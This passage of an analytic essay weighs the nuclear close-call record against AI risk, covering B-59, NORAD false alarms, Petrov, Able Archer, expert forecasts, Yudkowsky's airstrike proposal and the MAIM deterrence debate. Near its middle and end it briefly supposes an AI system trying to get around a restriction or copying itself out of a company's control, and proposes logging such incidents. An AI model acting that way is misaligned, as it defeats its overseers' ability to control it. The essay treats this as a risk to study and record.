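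Experts disagree about how many of these years carried a real risk of nuclear war. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin 2020) suggests that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last time anyone faced a real threat of thermonuclear war. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) reports that in 2022 American agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never did, so nobody learned whether the estimate was right.

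Future nuclear risk may also differ from past risk. Cold War leaders mostly had one rival to watch, whereas Perry World House now describes three great nuclear powers with unresolved disputes in several regions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect AI to speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. If they are right, even a perfect estimate of the risk in 1983 would be a poor guide to the risk in 2027.

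### Cuba and the submarine B-59

Hellman proposes studying close calls to learn more from the record. He compares each year to the toss of a coin that has always landed on tails, meaning peace. If the coin drops flat every time, it is probably weighted towards tails, but if it sometimes teeters on its edge first, there is more reason to worry about the next toss.

The world came close to nuclear war in October 1962. Early in the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers favoured bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba and then invading. They did not know that Soviet troops on the island also had battlefield nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet warheads reached Cuba on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said after learning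 of the battlefield weapons in 1992 that an invasion force "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire". He may have been too sure, because Moscow had ordered its commander on the island not to fire them without permission, and the officer in charge of the warheads later said that only madmen could unleash a nuclear war. But Kennedy chose a blockade without knowing about the weapons that made an invasion so dangerous.

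The most famous incident took place on 27 October, when American ships and aircraft hunted down the Soviet submarine B-59. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decides to fire a nuclear torpedo while explosions shake the submarine, and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, prevents a nuclear war by refusing to consent.

The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute at George Washington University, pieced together a less tidy account. B-59 surfaced that night to charge its batteries. Planes flew 20 or 30 metres overhead with searchlights on, firing cannon past the submarine. Savitsky, who had just climbed into the conning tower, thought the war had started. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow ladder. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling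 rather than attacking and calmed Savitsky down. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

Much of this comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. Three officers aboard B-59 also described the incident, but none witnessed the exchange on the tower. Peace News reads their accounts as agreeing that Savitsky gave the order while the submarine was still underwater and then changed his mind. In his only known public talk about the incident, in 1997, Arkhipov said merely that a captain in that position could have dived and considered himself at war. He did not mention his own part and complained that the journalist who broke the story was defaming the Soviet navy.

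Hellman thinks 25 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that B-59 would have used its nuclear torpedo, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. This method is very rough, and the estimate looks high if the order never left the conning tower. The National Interest's *Exposed* notes that the warhead also needed some preparation before anyone could fire it. Still, on the most dangerous day of the crisis, a frightened captain believed he was at war, and the Americans harassing him did not know he had a nuclear weapon.

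### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without him on board. Officers called off the alert after other warning systems showed no launches.

Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defence secretary, tells the best-known story about that day. He writes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from ringing Carter, in Gates's account, when a third call reported a false alarm. Gates heard this from Brzezinski years later, and parts of it are doubtful. The National Security Archive gives the number on the screens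 as 1,400. The November alarm also came in mid-morning, Washington time, so Brzezinski may have been remembering the alarm of 3 June 1980, which did happen at night.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software for testing the computers somehow fed a simulated attack into the live display, so the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, is also wrong. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the fault.

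In June 1980, a computer that normally reported "000" missiles began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so command posts saw reports of 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned President Carter that such faults would happen again, but promised that "human safeguards" left no chance of anyone doing something irreversible.

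The human safeguards did work, since people checked the computers' messages against the radars and satellites, found no sign of an attack, and stood the forces down. But the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that Brown was too confident, because a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis might have prompted a much more nervous response. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote at the time that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by his colleagues' complacency about them. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that a month before the November alarm, Brzezinski's military assistant had already received a false report of a missile, apparently launched from a submarine off Oregon.

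### Petrov and Able Archer

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at their command centre, told his superiors he thought the alarm was false, and he was right. People often call him the man who saved the world because they assume that the Soviet Union would have fired back as soon as its satellites detected an attack.

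Specialists in Soviet nuclear forces now doubt this. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov and any decision to fire, and the computer had already sent them the alarm automatically. The Soviet Union had also built its forces to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. At most, the General Staff would have given a preliminary order to ready the missiles, and nobody would have launched them before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. Petrov was one safeguard among several, though he showed courage in contradicting a computer system that its designers were proud of.

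That November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers practised the procedures for starting a nuclear war. Soviet commanders put some nuclear forces on alert and reportedly moved half of their 150 mobile medium-range missiles into the field. In the popular version, Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and nearly struck first.

No document from the Soviet archives supports the claim that the Soviets nearly struck first. The available records of the Soviet leadership don't mention the exercise, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not remember it when an interviewer asked in the 1990s. But many records remain secret, and some discussions may have taken place at the hospital bedside of Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader. American intelligence released in 2021 shows that one Soviet air commander in Eastern Europe ordered his units to prepare for the immediate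 use of nuclear weapons. American officers noticed unusual Soviet activity and chose not to raise their own alert. How close the two sides came to nuclear war is still unknown, and the danger may have come more from commanders in Germany and Poland than from anyone in Moscow.

### Luck or safeguards

Scholars disagree about whether nuclear close calls are proof of danger or of safety. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes them as "disturbing" and contrasts them with the comfortable belief that deterrence has worked. The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas goes further in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017), where he disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. He also thinks people are overconfident about managing a nuclear crisis. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas,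 2020), he complains that scholars have failed to account for the part luck played, even though political and military leaders have long admitted it.

*“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) takes the opposite side. Tertrais examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had been careful. In his view, none came very close to disaster.

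Neither side can win the argument by counting more or fewer crises, because a longer list makes crises look more common but each one less dangerous. None of Tertrais's 37 crises ended in nuclear war. By the same method as before, the chance that any one of them would do so could still have been as high as 8 per cent. His period contains roughly one crisis every two years, so the limit is about 4 per cent a year, almost exactly the same as the limit calculated from the years without nuclear war alone. If he had found 370 crises, the highest plausible chance for each would be about a tenth as large, and the yearly limit would hardly change.

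The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how close each incident came to nuclear war. Hellman's model for judging this is Concorde, which had no fatal crash before July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst, a piece of it ruptured a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire. Engineers could have foreseen this, because Concorde's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a tank. They could also have used fires on other aircraft to estimate the chance that the fuel would ignite and the plane would crash. Nobody has comparable figures for the last steps to nuclear war. Hellman suggests using war games and the outbreak of the First World War instead, and arrives at a risk of about 1 per cent a year. This is a reasonable guess, but much less secure than an engineer's estimate.

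The best way to judge a close call is to ask what stopped it. In 1980 it was a check that engineers had built for the purpose, using radars and satellites that did not depend on the faulty chip, which supports Tertrais. On the submarine B-59 it was a blocked ladder and the presence of Arkhipov, who was aboard only because he was chief of staff of the whole brigade. His good sense supports Tertrais's view of the people in charge, but no one had planned for him to be there. Kennedy did not know about the battlefield weapons in Cuba, and this is the strongest evidence for Pelopidas because no safeguard can account for a danger that nobody knows about.

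### Who would be left to notice

Some people dismiss the evidence from the years without nuclear war because nobody would have survived to record a war. Failed forecasts of extinction prove little for the same reason. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect.

If a thousand worlds had each run a 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war since 1949, about 461 would have had no war by 2026. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, about 926 would have had none. If nuclear war always killed everyone, historians would exist only in the worlds that had avoided it, and they could not tell from 77 years without one which group they were in. Some philosophers disagree, and the dispute is unresolved. They argue that being alive is itself evidence for the safer group, because about twice as many of its worlds still have people in them.

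Safety advocates cannot dismiss the nuclear record by pointing to missing witnesses, because most experts think a nuclear war would leave many survivors. In that case, the 539 more dangerous worlds that have had a war also contain historians who know about it, so the absence of a war from our history books is real evidence of lower risk. Counting people instead of worlds has a limited effect. A war that killed three people in five would reduce the two-to-one advantage of the lower risk to about 1.4 to one, and a war that killed 10 million would leave it almost unchanged.

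### What experts estimate

Because the record is consistent with such a wide range of risks, researchers have asked experts to narrow it. The largest survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The median answer was 5 per cent among the specialists and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10 per cent.

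Williams and her co-authors also collected earlier surveys. The wording varied so much that the figures only make sense beside the event each group had in mind:

| Who forecast, and when | Event | Median chance, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 0.11% |
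| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.05% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths before 2045 | about 0.25% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | about 0.05% |

All these figures are below the 3.8 per cent limit, so they are all consistent with the historical record. The record also gives little reason to prefer one 2024 group's estimate over the other's. At the experts' rate, 77 years without nuclear war would be 82 per cent likely, and at the superforecasters' rate, 96 per cent. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that had answers within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear wars. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study that also compared experts with superforecasters, treats their disagreement as a rough measure of the uncertainty. By that measure, the uncertainty in the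 2024 estimates is a factor of five.

The specialists thought the risk would change with events. They put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The typical participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. Even the lower estimates are worrying over long periods because, as Bunn points out, a chance of one in a thousand each year comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century.

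### Short records and changing machines

AI has a much shorter record than nuclear weapons. The public has had chatbots like ChatGPT for about four years, and AI has not caused a global catastrophe in that time. The calculation that gave 3.8 per cent for nuclear war gives 53 per cent for AI. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore strong evidence only against the view that one was more likely than not in any given year, and hardly any safety advocate has claimed that about the models of 2023.

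Even 53 per cent overstates what the record can show, because the calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. That assumption is tolerable for nuclear weapons, since a hydrogen bomb of 1965 could do much the same damage as one built today. It does not work for AI, because the models people use now can do things that those of 2023 could not. Most warnings concern systems more capable than any that exist, and the fact that people kept control of weaker systems is poor evidence that they could control stronger ones.

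The argument doesn't support safety advocates either, because a record too short to show that AI is safe can't show that it is dangerous. The luck that Pelopidas finds in 1962 has no bearing on whether a machine would try to escape. Both sides need to explain why the disaster would or would not happen, as Mueller at least tried to do for nuclear weapons.

Close calls could give AI researchers better evidence than the years without nuclear war do, if someone records them properly. Historians still disagree about whether Savitsky was above or below the water when he called for his torpedo, because the Soviet commanders tried to keep the incident secret for almost forty years. A company that finds its AI system trying to get around a restriction can save a complete log of what it did, note which safeguard stopped it, and rerun the situation to see how often that safeguard fails.

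## The claim that nuclear war was averted by effort

AI safety advocates argue that nuclear war has not happened because people feared it and acted to prevent it. If they are right, the Cold War warnings failed to come true because people acted on them, and skeptics are wrong to cite them as false alarms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nuclear war was averted by effort. Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, quotes their claim that people who saw where the world was heading "worked hard to change tracks". Johnson doubts the book's main thesis but agrees with it about nuclear war, and he lists the treaties, hotlines, satellite monitoring and rules against proliferation that those people built. He thinks they took the danger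 seriously because everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares criticise campaigners who talk about job losses or bioterrorism instead of extinction because they think extinction sounds too alarming. Soares recalls dinners where such campaigners brought up terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about a superintelligence killing everyone, perhaps within three years. The story shows that a politician can fear AI, but it doesn't show that his fear changed any decision.

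The nuclear claim holds only if fear changed what governments did and those changes prevented a war. Historians can look for changed decisions in letters, diaries and minutes, but they have much less evidence about whether a war would otherwise have happened.

### Ranking AI above nuclear war

Yudkowsky had already compared the two dangers in March 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an article for Time. He thought a six-month pause was far too short and called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on training the largest models. Under his proposal, governments would track every specialised chip sold and be willing to destroy, by airstrike, a forbidden data centre built by a country outside the agreement. He wanted diplomats to make preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and nuclear-armed allies to accept some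 risk of such an exchange.

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear attack. He had not written that. He explained on Twitter that he meant conventional airstrikes, which he thought should go ahead even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

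His ranking follows from his belief that AI will almost certainly kill everyone unless governments stop it. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, which is a high estimate. If only people alive today count, an airstrike is worth the risk when:

8 × (reduction in the chance of extinction) > 5 × (chance that the strike starts a nuclear war)

Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone, and that the strike would prevent it, should accept the strike even if it is certain to start a nuclear war, but a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent should refuse if the chance of starting one is above 16 per cent. That limit should be lower still, because destroying one data centre would not remove the whole danger. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI discussed the article, similarly wrote that the plan made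 sense at Yudkowsky's odds but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance of doom below 20 per cent.

Another reader there pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Somebody quickly replied that in both cases a country with nuclear weapons had attacked one without them. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* makes a similar objection to the 2025 book, saying its enforcement proposals "would stand a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". Next Big Idea Club's *Six Minutes to End Civilization* reverses Yudkowsky's ranking and calls nuclear war worse than any realistic outcome with AI.

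One commenter on the forum anticipated the skeptics' use of nuclear history. The commenter argued that if AI kept improving for a few years and nothing very bad happened, people might decide that the doomsayers had overreacted, and it would be harder to raise the alarm again.

### What fear changed

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the clearest case of fear changing a decision. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador later recalled handing his urgent cables to a telegraph company's messenger, who took them away by bicycle. A magazine editor had campaigned unsuccessfully for a direct line since 1960. In June 1963, eight months after the crisis, the two governments agreed to set one up.

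During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading for the area. That probably prevented a misunderstanding, though nobody can say whether one would have led to war. The hotline's history also suggests that living through a crisis moved leaders more than warnings had. vLex's *Arms Control and Disarmament* similarly dates the start of serious modern arms control to the Cuban crisis.

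Campaigners can claim more credit for the partial test ban of 1963. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis had collected children's milk teeth and found radioactive strontium from bomb tests in them. In November 1961, tens of thousands of American women marched against testing. President Eisenhower had already suspended American tests in 1958, partly in response to public opinion at home and abroad. But Kennedy also wanted to keep China from getting the bomb. He told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or let the United States do so, and Khrushchev was not interested. The ban ended most of the fallout that had frightened parents, but it did much less to reduce the danger of war, since both sides went on testing underground.

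Historians disagree about why states agreed to the later limits on missiles and warheads. Miller's account in *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* supports Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks the crises and near misses of the early Cold War drove a long effort "to cap the volcano", a phrase he takes from McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) is more cynical and argues that states often used arms control talks to gain an advantage, "all in the name of peace". The historian James Cameron emphasises the superpowers' shared interest in preserving their joint dominance of the world.

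The first big agreement, in 1972, gives the cynics some support. It froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so each side fitted more warheads to its missiles. The timing of later cuts also suggests that treaties were at least as much a result of good relations as a cause of them. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, credits the Moscow Treaty of 2002 with the largest numerical reductions of any nuclear arms treaty. Negotiators finished it quickly because the two governments were on fairly good terms.

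Leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all is better evidence that fear mattered. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained to colleagues about the taboo on atomic weapons and said they would have to destroy it, which suggests it was getting in his way. The United States failed to win in Korea and lost in Vietnam without using the bomb, though neither enemy had one. The Soviet Union also withdrew from Afghanistan without using it. American officials held back partly out of moral revulsion, but also because they worried about their allies, Soviet retaliation and the shortage of suitable targets. The public may feel the taboo less strongly than leaders do. In an experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians, if the alternative was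 a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

The mass campaigns of the 1980s did not get what they asked for at the time. As many as a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and President Reagan refused. European protesters failed to stop new American missiles from arriving in late 1983. But in 1981, partly to answer those protesters, Reagan had offered to cancel the missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to reject it. Moscow did reject it at first, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted much the same terms in 1987.

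Reagan's diary shows that fear affected him. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". The next month he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that somebody should tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech. By then he had also decided that his military build-up let him negotiate from strength, so historians still argue about how much the fear mattered.

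Gorbachev went further, holding that security between the two great powers could only be "mutual", according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*. He stopped Soviet underground tests from 1985 to 1987, although the United States kept testing, and let American scientists set up earthquake detectors near a Soviet test site. Soviet physicists who had met Western colleagues at conferences such as Pugwash helped persuade him. The Soviet economy was also failing, and he badly needed to spend less on weapons.

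Fear led governments to build weapons as well as to limit them. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb because he feared the Soviet Union would get one first. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that frightened people changed what governments did, but some of those changes made a war more dangerous.

### Deterrence, a lack of motive, and luck

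Most strategists give the main credit to deterrence, the expectation that anyone who launched a nuclear attack would suffer one in return. Goldstein and Salib, two scholars who write about the race to build advanced AI, call it central to the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war. Deterrence also works through fear, but this is leaders' fear of enemy missiles, which does not depend on marches or manifestos. *Nuclear deterrence and arms control* (2020) describes it as "less of a policy than a reality". Deterrence explains why Soviet and American armies avoided each other during decades of hostility, but it explains less well why neither country used the bomb on enemies that had none. Its past success is also no guarantee. According to a book review from the Arms Control Association, deterrence works "until it does not", for example if an irrational leader takes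 charge of a nuclear state.

John Mueller argues that the superpowers stayed at peace because they lacked a motive for war. Both had won the Second World War, were broadly content with what they held and remembered how destructive the war had been. If he is right, neither campaigners nor missiles made much difference. *The Nuclear Seduction* challenges his view. It finds that leaders repeatedly took reckless risks in Third World conflicts and admitted knowing that those risks could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. This finding is also a problem for advocates of arms control, because treaties about the number of missiles did nothing to settle those conflicts.

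Luck also played some part, at least in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hellman (2022), in *CMC at 60*, puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war in such a crisis above 10 per cent and doubts that humanity would survive ten of them.

These explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly true. Deterrence seems to have done the most to keep the superpowers from attacking each other. Fear made leaders more careful in crises and led them to set up a few useful tools, such as the hotline, but it did not stop the arms race. That is a much smaller achievement than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

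### How to recognise a self-defeating forecast

The claim that a disaster was averted because people heeded the warnings needs evidence, since anyone whose prediction failed can make it. The best evidence is a comparison with places where nobody heeded them. Before 2000, experts warned that computers would fail because many of them stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. But little went wrong in Italy or Russia either, even though they had done much less. The worst warnings were therefore probably exaggerated, although both countries also benefited from repairs that software makers had carried out elsewhere.

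A warning can be confirmed without a comparison case if the mechanism behind it is well understood. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases, their levels began to fall in the 1990s, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Scientists can tell that the warning was right because they can measure the gases and know what they do to ozone.

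Nuclear war offers no such comparison or mechanism, but historians can still ask whether people removed the cause that a forecaster named. C. P. Snow named the arms race, which continued for a quarter of a century after his warning, so his forecast was simply wrong. President Kennedy's fear of as many as 25 nuclear powers is a better example of a danger averted by effort, because the United States later stopped some of its allies from building the bomb. Bertrand Russell's October 1962 prediction of death within a week is harder to classify. Kennedy and Khrushchev did draw back because they were frightened, and Khrushchev publicly answered a telegram from Russell, but few historians think the telegram changed his mind.

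The same argument may soon arise over AI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI. If no catastrophe occurs in the next few years, safety advocates will be tempted to credit the slowdown, and skeptics will say there was nothing to prevent. Advocates could make their case easier to check by writing down now what they think would have happened without the slowdown, and which signs of it should appear despite the slowdown.

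### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The lesson for AI depends on why nuclear war did not happen. If campaigns and treaties prevented it, people who fear AI should campaign for treaties. If the superpowers had nothing worth fighting over, the precedent is worrying, because a country might well fight to stop a rival from gaining sole control of a superintelligence. If they avoided war by luck, nobody should want another standoff like theirs. If deterrence prevented war, governments might try to deter each other from building superintelligence.

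*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence for AI modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which each side could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither dares to strike. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each superpower could wreck the other's attempt to build a superintelligence, so neither would gain by racing. A government would have reason to stop a rival because the rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or might keep control and dominate everyone else.

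A government would begin by spying on a rival's projects and move on to secret sabotage if it saw something alarming. It would then launch open cyberattacks on data centres and, if nothing else worked, fire missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already the default, because the largest data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Building one underground would take three to five times as long. They reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would be the signal to stop. Without a way to check, each government would also suspect the others of continuing in secret.

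They do not think this standoff would stay stable by itself. They want governments to say in advance how they would respond to different provocations, put large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could confirm a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres. The precedent for this is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. It is a discouraging precedent because the United States left the treaty in 2002 to build such defences.

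Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that MAIM lacks two things nuclear deterrence depends on: everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, and everybody expects the victim to retaliate. There is no equally obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does not rely on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the rival finishes its project. They also think a vague threat can deter. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid.

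Hendrycks and Khoja cite American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons as a historical parallel. This hurts their case more than it helps. Those efforts have not settled the dispute, even though Iran had no bomb with which to retaliate. An attack by America or China on the other's data centres would be far more dangerous.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that MAIM's threat to destroy a rival's project would deter anyone. They argue that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it might as well keep going and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the country would have to spend time and money on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. That is reasonable, but it implies that MAIM might only slow a determined government down.

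The critics also worry that progress might speed up sharply once AI systems can do all the work of designing their successors. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks they could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival had time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the assumption behind this dispute, that outsiders can spot a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that companies may learn to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs. Governments would then be able to threaten only missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

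Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, turns the debate into a calculation, with the United States in the lead and China trying to stop it. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that China would do enough damage to delay the American project by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

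0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

His percentages are personal guesses, but the calculation is a useful warning. He thinks each step is more likely than not, but still concludes that MAIM will probably not work as its supporters expect, partly because the United States could expand its projects so gradually that China would never see a clear moment to strike.

MIRI's essay notes that MAIM resembles the plan in Yudkowsky's 2023 article. Yudkowsky wanted an international agreement first, with airstrikes as a last resort against countries outside it, whereas MAIM could start with threats and work towards an agreement. But both plans depend on deterrence through the threat of force, even though Yudkowsky credits hard work with preventing nuclear war.

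### Do Washington and Beijing share the fear?

Any of these plans would need the American and Chinese governments to believe that advanced AI endangers them both. Kennedy and Khrushchev believed this about nuclear war by the time they agreed on the hotline, because they had just come close to one. The evidence on whether today's leaders believe it about AI is mixed.

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but that nobody had said what would count as an incident. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to tell each other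 immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An AI channel would need a similar list of incidents, which might include a model copying itself out of a company's control.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the agreement with the Cold War's confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that made rivals less likely to misread each other. She does not consider it arms control, because it limits nothing and neither side can check what the other is doing. In describing the agreement, the Chinese government said that AI "must be kept under human control", while the American government focused on the dialogue and the channel. Lonergan adds that China's leaders see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power as well as to international security, so they may have a different danger in mind when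 they talk about AI's risks.

Both governments also want to win at AI. Shortly before the summit, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan makes AI central to its ambitions in science and technology. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have staked so much on competing that drastic joint action would be very difficult. The rival superpowers of the 1960s agreed on a hotline and a test ban, but those agreements required little sacrifice. Slowing down AI would mean giving up some of the economic and military power that each government hopes to gain from it.

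In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side explained how this would work, and that Washington was also tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies. The agreement extends one from 2024 between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are fairly easy to make, since no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. They also concern how armed forces use AI, so they would not stop a company in either country from building a system that nobody could control.

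### Arms control in 2026

The nuclear treaties and talks that safety advocates cite as a model for AI are in trouble. Perry World House blames the end of New START in February on Russia's war in Ukraine and on American worries that the US arsenal was too small to match both Russia's and China's growing one. At the NPT review conference in May, the chair cut the draft agreement down to the treaty's most basic principles, and the members still could not agree.

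Nuclear states are instead relying more on deterrence. France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal. The United States is planning much bigger missile defences, the Golden Dome, the kind of project the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to prevent. Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt a system designed for two superpowers to a world with three.

The loss of the treaties should now be raising the risk of nuclear war if arms control did much to prevent it, but should matter less if deterrence was almost entirely responsible. A few more years without a war would not show which explanation is right.

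Perry World House thinks AI could help revive nuclear diplomacy, because governments that will not discuss warhead numbers are still willing to talk about AI in nuclear forces. It hopes to find measures that both Beijing and Washington could accept, and expects them to stay relevant for years because armed forces adopt new technology much more slowly than companies develop it.

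## The warning that fear stifled nuclear power and will stifle AI

Some skeptics think fear of nuclear technology did more harm than the technology itself. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, argues that frightened governments abandoned nuclear power, that many people died as a result, and that governments are about to make the same mistake with AI. His argument is about power plants rather than bombs, so it doesn't depend on why there has been no nuclear war.

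### Andreessen's case

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) a week after the extinction statement. The essay does not mention nuclear power. In it, he attacks people who argue for a "precautionary stance" on the grounds that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code and has no goals. He also asks what evidence could prove the idea wrong.

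Marc Andreessen used the nuclear precedent in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He writes that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear ...", which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He says that President Nixon's Project Independence called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and that the country should have built them. He also says that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

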